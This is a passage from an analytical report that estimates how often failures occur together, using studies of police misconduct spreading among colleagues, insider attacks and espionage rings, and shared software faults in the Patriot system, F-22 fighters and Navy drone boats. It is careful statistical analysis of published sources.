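The comparison within squads gives c = 1, and the difference between squads is 2, which leaves one equation for the two unknowns, J and d. If J = 0.5 and d = 0, misconduct spreads, and each complaint's worth of it leads to half a complaint's worth among colleagues. If J = 0 and d = 1, misconduct doesn't spread, but recruits do worse without veterans to advise them. Both fit the data perfectly, as does J = 0.25 with d = 0.5. Another possible explanation is a shared posting, in which commanders send squads of recruits to harder districts.

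The value of J affects how much misconduct training can prevent. If training stops one officer from doing something that would draw a complaint, the squad avoids two complaints in total when J is 0.5 but only one when J is 0. To estimate J, an analyst needs an event that changes some officers' conduct or circumstances and can affect their colleagues only through them. The London study and one of the two Chicago studies below look for such an event.

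### London officers who change groups

Edika Quispe-Torreblanca and Neil Stewart (2019) studied about 35,000 officers and staff of London's Metropolitan Police from 2011 to 2014. They treated people with the same line manager as one group and measured misconduct by allegations. Officers who change groups bring their past records with them, so a group's exposure to misconduct changes for reasons other than its own beat and habits. Quispe-Torreblanca and Stewart used these moves as an instrumental variable, a source of variation that should affect the outcome only through the factor under study.

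PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion* reports that a 10% increase in the proportion of an officer's peers with a history of misconduct raised that officer's chance of misconduct over the next three months by nearly 8%. PBS's example of a 10% increase is one such person joining a group of ten. Conversely, officers behaved better when the number of peers with a record fell.

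If an officer's usual chance of an allegation in three months is 5%, an 8% rise takes it to 5.4%. A newcomer with a record who joins nine others would add about 0.036 allegations among them, or one for every 28 such transfers. But a "10% rise" in the share of colleagues with a record can also mean an increase from 10 officers in 100 to 11, in which case the newcomer would have roughly ten times the effect. That difference is large enough to determine whether transferring troublesome officers is a minor nuisance or a serious mistake.

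The design deals well with a shared beat, because the newcomer's record comes from somewhere else. It deals less well with selection if managers send officers with records to groups that are already deteriorating. Detection is the hardest problem, because the people in each group share a line manager, who decides whom to refer. If the manager watches the whole group more closely because a newcomer has a record, allegations will rise even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

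### Chicago complaints and Chicago injuries

Ouellet, Hashimi and colleagues (2019), in *Network Exposure and Excessive Use of Force*, studied 8,642 Chicago officers whom complainants had named more than once. They linked officers named in the same complaint and found that officers later drew more excessive-force complaints when a higher proportion of their co-accused had a history of such complaints. They suggest that officers may learn misconduct from peers and pass it on.

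The study's only protection against confounding is its use of frailty models, which give each officer a hidden personal rate of complaints and so allow for stable differences between individuals. Nothing external changed who worked with whom. Officers accused together have usually worked the same streets on the same shifts, and they may have chosen each other as partners. Simpson and Kirk also object that a network built from shared accusations leaves out colleagues with clean records. The study shows that an officer's co-accused help to predict future complaints, which could be useful to a department, but it gives little reason to prefer influence between officers over the other explanations.

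Holz, Rivera and Ba (2023), in *Peer Effects in Police Use of Force*, used a stronger design in the same city. Chicago calls successful applicants to its police academy in lottery order, so recruits do not choose their classmates. After training, the department spreads them over 22 districts. Holz and colleagues followed 3,461 officers. They studied each officer in the week after a suspect injured a former classmate in a different district, and compared that officer with others in the same district and week who had no injured classmate.

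An injury to a former classmate was associated with a 24% higher chance of using force in the following week without any controls, and a 7% higher chance with controls for the officer and for the district in that week. More than two-thirds of the raw association came from shared circumstances and differences between officers. The remaining effect faded after about a week, was twice as large when the classmate was of the same race, and shrank as officers gained experience. Officers did not react to injuries in which the suspect had not attacked anyone, which suggests that the attack, not the absence of a colleague, caused the effect.

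Holz and colleagues also tested for copying. They examined whether officers used more force after a former classmate had used force without being hurt, drawing on more than 14,000 such occasions. The raw correlation was strong, but after the controls it was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this setting, officers responded to their classmates' injuries, probably out of anger or fear, but not to their classmates' use of force.

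This study removes more confounding than the others. The lottery prevents selection, the separate districts rule out a shared beat, and the timing of the injury avoids the reflection problem, because nobody's use of force in one district caused an assault on an officer in another. However, the result applies only to officers who no longer work together. Holz and colleagues expect a larger effect among officers who do, but their design cannot measure it.

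A convincing causal effect can still imply almost no dependence. Officers used force in 1.78% of weeks, so a 7% increase after learning of a classmate's injury raises the rate to about 1.90%. An officer has roughly a one-in-eight chance of learning of such an injury in any week. If we treat those weeks as Eckhardt and Lee treat difficult inputs, the variance of the rate divided by Q(1−Q) gives a pairwise correlation of about 0.00001 between two classmates from this cause alone. Holz and colleagues could detect the effect because they had almost a million officer-weeks of data, but it would hardly change the chance of two officers using force in the same week.

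The academy may affect officers' later conduct in other ways. Rivera (2021) found that the racial diversity of a training cohort changed how both its White and minority officers later policed. Officers from more diverse cohorts made fewer arrests, of better average quality, but no fewer for serious crimes. Cohort diversity is a shared cause that acts years before the conduct it affects, and comparing colleagues' records from one station would not reveal it.

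### Dallas patrols sent to the same calls

Simpson and Kirk studied whether misconduct spreads between officers through everyday work. They used the 1,165,136 emergency calls that 3,475 Dallas officers answered in 2013 and 2014. They linked officers whom dispatchers had sent to the same incident, counting only incidents small enough for the officers to have talked. For each officer on each day, they added up recent calls shared with colleagues who committed misconduct on the day of the call and were punished for it, giving older calls less weight.

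One more such call was associated with a 19% lower rate of misconduct, but the estimate was too noisy to distinguish from no effect (p = 0.197). The p-value implies a 95% range for the rate ratio of about 0.6 to 1.1, so a small harmful effect remains possible. The estimate changed when Simpson and Kirk let the influence of older calls fade faster, but no version supported contagion. Adding a frailty term for each officer improved the model, and officers' estimated rates ranged from about 20% below average to 75% above it. Simpson and Kirk caution that this variation may reflect officers' situations as well as their character.

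Dispatchers decided who went to each call, so officers had little chance to choose companions. This removes some selection, but officers who share calls also share districts and shifts, and the model adjusts for these only roughly. These faults would normally make colleagues look more alike, so they are unlikely to explain a null result. The rarity of misconduct and the way it was measured may explain it better. Misconduct occurred on only 1,082 of 2.5 million officer-days, and a colleague with ten past offences counted as well behaved on any day without a new one. Simpson and Kirk also excluded the 131 incidents that involved several officers, in order to model individuals, so their data left out any misconduct that spread between officers during a single incident.

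| Study | What is meant to remove confounding | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, in PBS's account | Officers who change groups bring records from elsewhere | 10% more peers with a record, nearly 8% higher chance of misconduct | Managers may watch the group more closely |
| Ouellet and colleagues, Chicago | A hidden personal rate for each officer | Co-accused with force complaints predict more of them | Shared streets, chosen partners |
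| Holz and colleagues, Chicago | Academy lottery and timing of injuries in other districts | 7% more force after a classmate's injury, no copying | Says nothing about current partners |
| Simpson and Kirk, Dallas | Dispatchers choose who attends a call | No detectable effect | Rare, mostly minor offences |

The four results contradict each other less directly than they seem to. The London study measures allegations among people with the same manager, the Dallas study measures punishments among people who met at a call, and the two Chicago studies measure force or complaints about it. All four results could be correct if influence spreads through managers and friends but not through brief encounters. The evidence does not establish this, and differences in detection could explain part of the pattern.

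### Soldiers who answer surveys alike

Armies rarely publish misconduct files of this kind. Holz and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Murphy found that misconduct by US Army soldiers tends to occur around the same time as misconduct by their peers. Peer influence would produce this pattern, but so would a hard month or a change of commander.

Surveys of soldiers are much more common, and military psychologists, Paul Bliese and his co-authors among them, have analysed the answers of soldiers grouped in companies. Their usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation in answers that lies between companies and not within them:

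ICC = between-company variance / (between-company variance + within-company variance)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) equals the correlation ρ between the answers of two soldiers drawn from one company. If the ICC for trust in the company commander is 0.1, company membership explains a tenth of the variation in trust, so soldiers in one company still disagree widely. But the average of 100 soldiers' answers is a very stable measure of the company, with a reliability of 100 × 0.1/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or 0.92. Researchers report both numbers, and someone who mistakes 0.92 for the agreement between soldiers will greatly overestimate it.

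Neither number is a correlation in conduct. In a simple model, soldiers' willingness to obey follows a bell curve with an ICC of 0.1, and a soldier refuses an order when his or her willingness is below some threshold. The correlation between two soldiers' refusals is then 0.064 for an order that half the soldiers refuse, but 0.009 for an order that only one in 100 refuses. The correlation in conduct differs sevenfold with the same agreement in attitude, even though conduct in this model follows attitude exactly.

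How people act also depends on what others do. All the soldiers in a company may privately think an order is wrong and still carry it out, because each expects to be the only one to refuse. If one soldier does refuse, the rest may follow within a minute. A survey taken the day before would show the same attitudes whether the company went on to obey or refuse. An intraclass correlation calculated from a questionnaire can therefore be far too high or far too low as an estimate of how alike the soldiers' actions will be.

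### Refusing an unlawful order

Police misconduct data bear on one part of this question, whether officers stop a colleague who is breaking the law. For a public protected by law, standing by is a failure, as obeying an unlawful order would be. When the Minneapolis officer Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd in 2020, three other officers did not stop him, so all four failed the public on the same occasion. Two of the three were rookies, and Chauvin had been a training officer despite 22 complaints against him.

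The rates in these studies cannot be used as a β or a ρ for obedience. The officers in these files mostly acted without a superior's authority, unlike an officer who obeys an unlawful order. The files also leave out the occasions when somebody refused to join in. A department that counts only complaints will include the joint failures that citizens report but miss the cases in which a second officer quietly pulled the first one away.

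If people under one manager come to behave alike, as the London result suggests, using several squads with different managers offers more protection against misconduct than using one large squad. Distance between officers may offer less protection. Holz and colleagues found that news of an injured classmate reached officers in other districts within a week and made them more likely to use force, with twice as strong an effect on officers of the same race as the classmate. If a government orders police onto the streets just after protesters have hurt some of them, officers across the city may all be slightly more inclined towards violence.

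Better records would allow a more direct estimate. For each use of force that a court or a review later finds unlawful, a department could list every officer present and note who tried to stop it. These records would show how many of the officers present failed to act, which is the kind of count used in the alpha-factor model.

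## Guards, soldiers and spies who betray alone or in groups

When a bodyguard kills the person he protects, or an official sells secrets, investigators usually try to find out who else took part. An analyst can sort such incidents by the number of participants, as engineers sort pump failures by the number of pumps involved, and compute alpha factors from them. Here, a person fails by betraying whoever relied on him, such as a prime minister, an allied army or a government. The counts that follow cover individuals and small groups, not mutinies or coups by whole units.

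### The killing of Indira Gandhi

On 31 October 1984 Beant Singh and Satwant Singh, two Sikh bodyguards of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, shot her dead at her home in New Delhi. That June she had sent the army into the Golden Temple at Amritsar, the holiest Sikh shrine, to remove armed militants. Many Sikhs regarded the assault as sacrilege, including some who had no sympathy for the militants.

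An analyst of plant failures would call the army's assault on the Golden Temple the cause and the guards' shared religion the coupling factor. The shock was non-lethal in the model's sense, since only two of Indira Gandhi's guards attacked her. Other guards seized the two men and shot them, killing Beant Singh. If the group is the two men posted together, both members failed, but if it is the whole bodyguard, only two of many did.

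The shared motive doesn't explain why both men attacked at the same moment, which would be unlikely if each had decided alone. Indian courts also later convicted Beant Singh's uncle, Kehar Singh, of conspiracy. The attack therefore probably combined a shared cause, a grievance held by many Sikhs, with propagation between the few who acted on it.

According to reports, officials proposed removing Sikhs from Gandhi's guard after the assault, and she refused because she did not want to appear hostile to a whole religion. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) repeats a stronger version from a guide to insider threats by the security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan. In that version, the killers were the Sikh bodyguards Gandhi trusted most, and she had insisted that only they should guard her.

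If, for illustration, 30 of 150 guards were Sikhs, removing them all would have removed the two killers and 28 men who did nothing wrong. It would also have insulted Sikhs in general at a time when the government needed their trust. Still, officials who saw even a 1 in 20 chance that a Sikh guard would kill the prime minister might reasonably have thought 30 transfers justified. Moving the men temporarily to other duties would have done less harm than dismissing them.

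Another option was to post Sikhs only alongside guards of other faiths. This would have kept the two killers apart but might not have saved Gandhi, because one armed man at close range was enough. A bodyguard unit works only if every armed member near the protected person is loyal. As in the earlier example where all three units had to obey, dependence between members does not raise the chance of failure. Dependence matters more when one member's job is to stop another.

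American records give a better idea of how many people screening by a shared trait would exclude. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, studied 150 spies for the Pentagon's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC. About 26 of them (17%) were naturalised citizens, compared with 3.8% of the population in 2000. If three million people had held access to secrets over the period, and 3.8% of them were naturalised, a ban on naturalised citizens would have excluded 114,000 people to stop at most 26 spies, or about 4,400 people per spy. It would not have stopped the other 83% of spies. Herbig and Wiskoff say that such a small group of spies does not cast doubt on citizens with foreign connections.

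### Afghan forces who attacked their allies

From 2007, members of the Afghan army and police repeatedly attacked the foreign troops who trained and fought beside them. The coalition called these green-on-blue attacks, green being the Afghan forces and blue its own. Long War Journal's *Green-on-blue attacks in Afghanistan* (2012, updated until June 2017) describes 95 attacks, although it gives a total of 96. Shortland, Nader and colleagues searched more widely for *Murder on Maneuver* (2018) and found 112 attacks up to October 2013.

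| Year | Attacks described by Long War Journal | Of these, with several attackers | Attacks found by Shortland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | not covered | not covered | 3 |
| 2008 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2009 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| 2010 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 2011 | 15 | 0 | 22 |
| 2012 | 44 | 10 | 48 |
| 2013 | 13 | 3 | 13 |
| 2014–2017 | 11 | 2 | not covered |
| Total | 95 | 15 | 112 |

Long War Journal's descriptions mention one attacker in 80 attacks, two in 8, and three or more in 3. Another 4 attacks had several attackers, but the descriptions do not give the number. α_1 is therefore 80/95 (0.84). If pairs carried out all 4 unclear attacks, α_2 is 12/95 (0.13) and the share with three or more attackers is 3/95 (0.03). If larger groups carried out all 4, α_2 is 8/95 (0.08) and the share with three or more is 7/95 (0.07).

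Shortland and colleagues also count 80 attacks by one person, but out of 112, or 71%. The other 32 attacks (29%) should not all be counted as joint, because nobody recorded the number of attackers for some of them, unless one of the published figures is wrong. The paper reports 153 attackers in all, no more than 7 in any attack, and a standard deviation of 1.13 attackers per attack. If each of the 32 attacks had at least two attackers, the standard deviation could not exceed 0.83.

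*Murder on Maneuver* lists the fates of more than one attacker in only 13 attacks. That is 14% of the 93 attacks whose attackers can be counted this way, close to Long War Journal's 16% for joint attacks. The true share could be higher, because the list gives a single fate for a March 2013 attack in Kapisa province that Long War Journal describes as having three attackers. The two lists are also not independent, since Shortland and colleagues started from existing lists.

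All 15 joint attacks recorded by Long War Journal date from 2012 or later. If they had been distributed at random among the 95 attacks, the chance of this would be about 1 in 250. The Taliban were publicly urging Afghan soldiers to turn on the coalition by then, which may have encouraged joint attacks. But Long War Journal's editors say that reporting was sparse in the early years, and the descriptions of two early attacks do not make clear whether there was a second attacker.

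Alpha factors do not give the probability that a soldier will join a colleague's attack, because nobody recorded how many Afghans were present and did not join. When failures are this rare, that probability approximately equals the pairwise correlation ρ. The 91 attacks with a known number of attackers involved 107 attackers, counting five in the largest attack, and the average attacker had 0.45 accomplices. If ten Afghans were present each time, including the attacker, ρ is 0.45/9, or about 0.05. If thirty were present, it is about 0.015. Both are far above the chance that a given soldier would have attacked on the same day for unrelated reasons, but they differ threefold because the number of Afghans present is a guess.

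Some joint attacks seem to have spread on the spot. In September 2012 an Afghan soldier at a checkpoint in Wardak province shot the senior American in a patrol. When the Americans fired back, a second Afghan soldier opened fire on them, and soon Afghans were shooting from several directions. The second soldier may have been an accomplice, or he may have thought that the Americans were attacking his post. If he thought so, the coalition would still count his act as a failure, but disloyalty would not be the cause.

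Separate attacks may also share a cause. Shortland and colleagues count 12 attacks in August 2012, a quarter of that year's 48. If the 48 had fallen at random through the year, the chance of at least one month having 12 or more would have been under 1%. Shortland and colleagues cite interviews in which detained attackers mentioned two national grievances, the burning of Qurans by an American pastor and an American sergeant's killing of Afghan civilians. An alpha factor that treats each attack as a separate event misses any such dependence. An analyst who treated the whole Afghan force as the group and a month as the time limit might record the dozen August attacks as one common-cause event.

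Accounts of the causes differed. The coalition's commander, General John Allen, attributed about half of the attacks to Taliban infiltrators in May 2012, but in August he put infiltration and coercion together at about a quarter. The researcher Marc Sageman concluded that personal quarrels caused none of the 49 attacks he studied and that insurgents had won over only seven of the attackers. An estimate of β would depend on which account the analyst accepted.

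Shortland and colleagues tested one possible shared cause, civilian deaths and injuries inflicted by the coalition. They found no significant link between these casualties and attacks in the same region and month, or between national casualties and attacks one, three or six months later. Doubling the number of coalition troops in a region multiplied the odds of at least one attack that month by 5.4 (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 11.0). More troops meant more contact with armed Afghans, so attacks could cluster without any new motive. Troop numbers are an imperfect measure of contact, because in 2012 the coalition began to limit joint operations while its force was still large.

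The lists also leave out many incidents. The coalition generally did not announce attacks that killed nobody, and it classified the total. Long War Journal describes only six that hurt no one on the coalition side. If another 80 lone attacks went unreported, matching the number it describes, the joint share would fall from 16% to 9%. *Green on Blue Attacks Are Only a Small Part of the Problem*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, criticizes officials for publishing no figures for attempts or for attacks by Afghans on each other. The missing figures on attacks among Afghans became more important as foreign troops left. According to an inspector general's report quoted by Task & Purpose, insider attacks on Afghan forces and the resulting casualties had remained high since 2015 relative to those on coalition troops.

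### American spies and their partners

Herbig and Wiskoff included people whom the government had prosecuted for espionage or attempted espionage, and others, such as defectors, against whom there was clear evidence. Of their 150 spies, 86 acted alone, 39 in pairs and 25 in groups of three or more. So 43% had partners, but that percentage can't be used as an alpha factor, which is a fraction of incidents rather than people.

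Both members of 12 pairs are among the 150 spies. Another 15 spies had partners who were foreign or never indicted, for a total of 27 pairs. The 25 people in larger groups belonged to 8 rings, so there were 86 + 27 + 8 = 121 incidents. This gives α_1 = 86/121 = 0.71 and α_2 = 27/121 = 0.22, and the share of incidents with three or more participants is 8/121 = 0.07. Only 29% of incidents had more than one participant. As with pumps, counting people instead of events makes dependence look greater, because a ring of seven is counted seven times.

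Many partners never held a position of trust. Christopher Boyce had access to secrets through his job at a government contractor, but his partner, Andrew Lee, had no clearance. Only cases in which both partners were employees help a planner estimate whether a second employee would stop the first. According to Herbig's list of offenders, in five of the 12 pairs both partners belonged to the same armed service, and in a sixth both men worked for the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Only two rings clearly had three or more serving members, one led by the naval warrant officer John Walker and the other by the army sergeant Clyde Conrad.

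| Record | Incidents | One participant | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghan attacks, Long War Journal | 95 | 0.84 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.03–0.07 |
| American spies, all participants, Herbig and Wiskoff | 121 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| American spies, trusted insiders only | 121 | up to 0.93 | at least 0.05 | at least 0.02 |

The last row gives limits because some of the 15 unlisted partners may have been insiders. Its first column also includes the few incidents with no insider.

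Herbig extends the record to 2015 and 209 offenders but does not give separate counts for lone spies, pairs and rings, so the older study remains the source for these factors. Herbig also covers more kinds of offence, including leaks to the public, and counts as an offender the army analyst Chelsea Manning, who gave classified files to WikiLeaks. The government regarded that leak as a betrayal, but some members of the public thought Manning had served them.

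Both studies use open sources, so they cannot include spies who have not been caught or whose cases remain secret. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute part of a threefold increase in public cases in the 1980s to new laws and the government's greater willingness to prosecute spies. A wave of arrests may therefore be weak evidence that more people were betraying the country at once.

Investigators might find groups more easily than individuals. Suppose each participant has one chance in ten of making a mistake that exposes the whole incident. Investigators would then discover 10% of lone betrayals, 19% of those by pairs and 27% of those by three people. Correcting for this would raise α_1 from 0.71 to 0.83 and lower α_2 from 0.22 to 0.14. The share of incidents involving three or more people would fall from 0.07 to 0.03.

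In the data, lone spies tended to be caught earlier than those in pairs or groups. The authorities intercepted 31% of lone spies before they passed any information, but only 18% of those in pairs and 20% of those in groups. Among spies who did pass information, about 39% of lone spies lasted less than a year, compared with one of the 20 in groups. Nearly half of those 20 spied for five years or more. If rings usually last longer, more of them may still be undiscovered, and the recorded α_1 would then be too high.

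Whether spies volunteered or were recruited explains much of the difference in interception rates between lone spies and those who worked with others. About three-quarters of lone spies volunteered, often by contacting an embassy that the FBI was watching, while 60% of those in groups were recruited. The authorities intercepted 38% of all volunteers but only about 6% of recruits, who had experienced people to guide them. If interception depended only on this difference, the authorities would have intercepted 30% of lone spies, 24% of pairs and 19% of groups. The observed figures are 31%, 18% and 20%. Having a partner may therefore have protected spies less than having an experienced guide.

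### Friends and relatives as recruits

Many spy rings grew by propagation, as one spy recruited the next. John Walker feared losing his access to secrets when he retired from the navy in the 1970s, so he recruited his best friend, and later his brother and his son. Robert Lee Johnson, an army sergeant in Berlin, began spying for the Soviet Union after the army passed him over for promotion. He then angered his Soviet handlers by recruiting a fellow sergeant, James Mintkenbaugh, without asking them.

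Of the 32 recruits in pairs and groups in Herbig and Wiskoff's data, friends or relatives recruited 20 and foreign intelligence services recruited 12. Among lone spies, friends or relatives recruited 2 and foreign intelligence services recruited 20. Herbig and Wiskoff know how the recruiter started spying in 18 of the cases where a friend or relative did the recruiting, and half of those recruiters had themselves been recruited.

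Herbig reports that friends or relatives recruited 30 of the 87 recruits in the larger data set. That is roughly one new spy for every seven of the 209 offenders, so on average this kind of recruitment dies out quickly. The true rate among American insiders is probably lower, because some of the recruiters were foreigners or outsiders. The number recruited also varies widely from spy to spy. Walker alone recruited three of the 30, and a rule based on the average spy would not have stopped him.

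Screening for shared vulnerabilities, such as debt or a relative abroad, does little to stop spies from recruiting friends and relatives. Walker's son could be recruited without sharing his father's grievances. Keeping close friends and relatives from handling the same secrets would prevent more of these recruitments, but it would not have stopped Walker from recruiting his brother, who worked for a different employer.

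### Theft from nuclear and other guarded sites

Estimating alpha factors for theft by insiders at nuclear sites would require a list of thefts and attempts, with the number of insiders in each. A collection of instructive cases cannot replace that list. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threat* (2014), as Herbig describes it, draws lessons for nuclear managers from incidents in many fields, including intelligence, banking, gambling and pharmaceuticals. If writers choose cases to illustrate mistakes, the proportion that involve two people depends on their choices and does not measure how often insiders cooperate.

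One of their lessons does apply to common causes. Managers often assume that staff follow security rules, while guards sleep at their desks or prop doors open because the rules get in the way of other work. These guards do not intend to steal anything, but a habit shared by the whole shift can disable several barriers at once. One disloyal employee can then do what would otherwise require accomplices. Records of the theft would list one participant, even though several barriers had failed.

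### Colleagues who refuse or keep silent

The alpha factor α_2 depends partly on whether colleagues who refuse to join a crime report being approached. Suppose that ten employees each ask one colleague for help, and only one colleague agrees. If the other nine colleagues report the approach, the record contains one pair and nine lone offenders, and α_2 is 0.1. If they say nothing and the would-be traitors give up, the record contains only the pair, and α_2 is 1, although the colleagues were equally willing to commit the crime in both cases.

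Many people are reluctant to report a co-worker who breaks security rules. In a 1994 national poll that PERSEREC sponsored, half of Americans said they would report the person at once, and half said they would first advise the person to stop. People with clearances have a duty to report, but Herbig describes their actual rate of reporting as extremely low. Periodic vetting has not made up for this low rate. At least six Americans in Herbig and Wiskoff's study passed security screening while already spying.

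When a lone spy's colleagues notice something and keep quiet, the espionage record lists one participant, but the government has had several failures. Whether a two-person rule would have stopped the spy depends on how likely the second person was to speak up. To estimate that likelihood, an agency would need to log every known attempt to recruit its staff and every reported suspicion, including those that led to no crime, and ask after each arrest who had noticed something and said nothing.

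## Weapons that run the same software

A fault in a weapon's program is present in every copy from the day the manufacturer installs it, whereas a spy has to recruit each accomplice. The fault causes a failure only when a unit meets the conditions that trigger it, so units with the same fault may fail together, years apart or never. The number that fail on one occasion can be far smaller than the number that have the fault.

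### Two aircraft shot down in the Iraq war

The Patriot is an American air-defence system with a radar and a computer that track targets and guide missiles to them. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq it was there to stop ballistic missiles, but its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot crew fired at what their screen showed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The target was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and both crew members died. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

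The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry into the Tornado accident found eight contributory factors, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Five of them could affect many units. The Patriot computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just the known Iraqi threat. The rules of engagement did too little to protect friendly aircraft, and crews had learned to engage early and trust the system. Planners had written the air routes without allowing for the Patriots' positions, and pilots had misleading instructions about flying without a working IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that replies automatically when another unit's equipment queries it.

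The other three factors were specific to this battery and aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for one of the two main IFF modes. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show.

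Defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The causes of the Tornado's loss worked only in combination, unlike in the earlier example of guards who share a radio net and a commander, where either one could disable the whole shift. The board concluded that a reply in the encrypted IFF mode would have prevented the attack. A short delay in firing probably would have too, it found, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The broad criteria endangered every friendly aircraft, and the local faults determined which one the Patriots hit.

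A different software problem led to the loss of the F/A-18. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that when Patriot radars close to each other tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track, even if neither radar was faulty. A nearby battery that a planner might count as a spare could therefore help cause the failure.

The two losses did share a cause in the way the army used the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. It also found that the encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly and that air-defence systems shared too little information. Correcting the criteria for anti-radiation missiles would have left the false tracks in place, but giving crews more control might have helped in both cases. The board warned,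 however, that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

### How many batteries had the fault

The Defense Science Board counted up to 40 American fire units and 22 from four other countries. If all used the same broad criteria, 62 units were exposed and one of them (1.6%) fired at the Tornado. The 62 is an upper limit because neither the British board nor the American one said in its published summary that every unit had identical settings.

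*Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) attributes the 2003 failure to a single battery's identification system and contrasts it with a fault in an AI model, which would appear in every unit using that model. The British findings don't support so sharp a contrast, because the board blamed generic criteria in the Patriot computer as well as the battery's missing codes.

The 1.6% doesn't measure how many batteries would have made the same mistake. The Tornado appeared to be heading straight for the battery that shot it down, but a battery off to one side would have seen it on a different path. An analyst of plant failures might therefore code the shootdown as a partial event.

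The Tornado was one loss in about 41,000 coalition sorties. If one sortie in 1,000 had a silent IFF (an invented figure), about 41 flights would have been in similar danger, and the loss rate among them would have been one in 41. Both rates describe the same software, but the first is lower because most flights gave it no opportunity to make this error.

### Crews who trusted the system

A Patriot's crew is supposed to check its computer's work. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and their main evidence was a symbol the computer had produced. They also queried the aircraft's IFF and got no response. Like a nurse who has already heard the right dose from a colleague, they would have found it hard to reach an independent conclusion. Other crews had learned the same doctrine, so a different crew would probably have made little difference.

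Trusting the Patriot's software made more sense for the war its designers expected, with many enemy missiles, than for the war in Iraq, with few missiles and a great many friendly aircraft. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Patriots also fired at two friendly aircraft. On these figures, a crew who fired whenever the computer identified a threat would have been right 9 times out of 11, or 82% of the time. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, with the same number of friendly aircraft and the same rate of error, the crew would have been right 99.8% of the time.

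Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents among twelve engagements. In the third, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him. He mistook a friendly battery for an enemy one, the reverse of the Patriot crews' mistake.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Ding doubts that even experienced crews could have reduced the risk much, because the IFF problems left them little time or information to overrule the computer. The British finding about delay suggests that the Tornado's crew might have survived if the Patriot crew had waited. But waiting is dangerous if the target really is an anti-radiation missile, and no crew can know that beforehand.

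The battery followed its rules of engagement, as the army required, but it failed the Tornado's crew, who relied on it not to shoot at them.

### Fighters that lost navigation together

In February 2007 the US Air Force sent twelve F-22 fighters from Hawaii to Japan on the aircraft's first overseas deployment. The Associated Press (2007) reported that the computer systems of six jets failed as the aircraft crossed the international date line, crippling navigation and hindering communications. Time reported that none of the F-22's 1.7 million lines of code covered crossing the line, and that the trouble began about a third of the way through the journey, which is roughly where the line lies. The Air Force declined to give details when FlightGlobal asked about the date line soon after the flight.

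The share of jets affected depends on which group an analyst chooses:

- The Associated Press describes a test flight of six jets, all of which failed, so the share is 1.
- Computerwoche's *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch* has a dozen jets on their way when six failed, so the share is 0.5.
- The Air Force had to correct roughly 87 jets, so the share of the fleet that failed that day is about 0.07.

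The first two accounts would agree if the jets flew in two groups of six and the second turned back before reaching the line. In that case, every jet that crossed the line failed. The other 81 or so had the same fault but did not cross it.

Several pilots tried to restart their systems without success. Restarting can clear a temporary error, but here it ran the same program under the same conditions. The jets' refueling tankers led them home. Don Sheppard, a retired general, told CNN that the pilots "could have been in real trouble", according to a transcript published by Defense Industry Daily. The tankers were more useful to the pilots than any number of extra F-22s would have been, because the tankers ran different software.

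### Drone boats that stopped or collided

The US Navy had several failures in 2025 while testing small boats that steer themselves. In May it tried to launch 30 boats that used Lattice, a program from the defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, and crews towed them to shore until 9 a.m. the next day, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* says that more than a dozen boats failed, so the share that failed was between 0.43 and 1. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of an extreme risk to the force unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration. This suggests a shared fault, though it might have been in the settings rather than the program.

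Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026), an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes how one boat failed alone in June. An operator on the dock accidentally disabled the lock that kept the boat, which ran L3Harris software, out of autonomous mode. The boat was under tow, but its program required it to stay 80 metres from other objects, so it sped away while still tied to the towboat, which capsized. The captain escaped serious injury.

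The operator's mistake affected one boat, but any other boat with the same rule might have behaved the same way if someone had switched it on under tow. The program followed its instructions in a situation they did not suit, which is a different problem from AI agents exceeding their instructions. Engineers then added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands.

In July one boat stalled in a test and another ran into it. Reuters reported that the two came from rival builders, Saronic and BlackSea. The failure propagated because the stalled boat became an obstacle for the second. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents came from both human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. A navy that buys from several companies depends less on any one program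 but has more connections between programs, and these can fail too.

### Boats that lost a shared service

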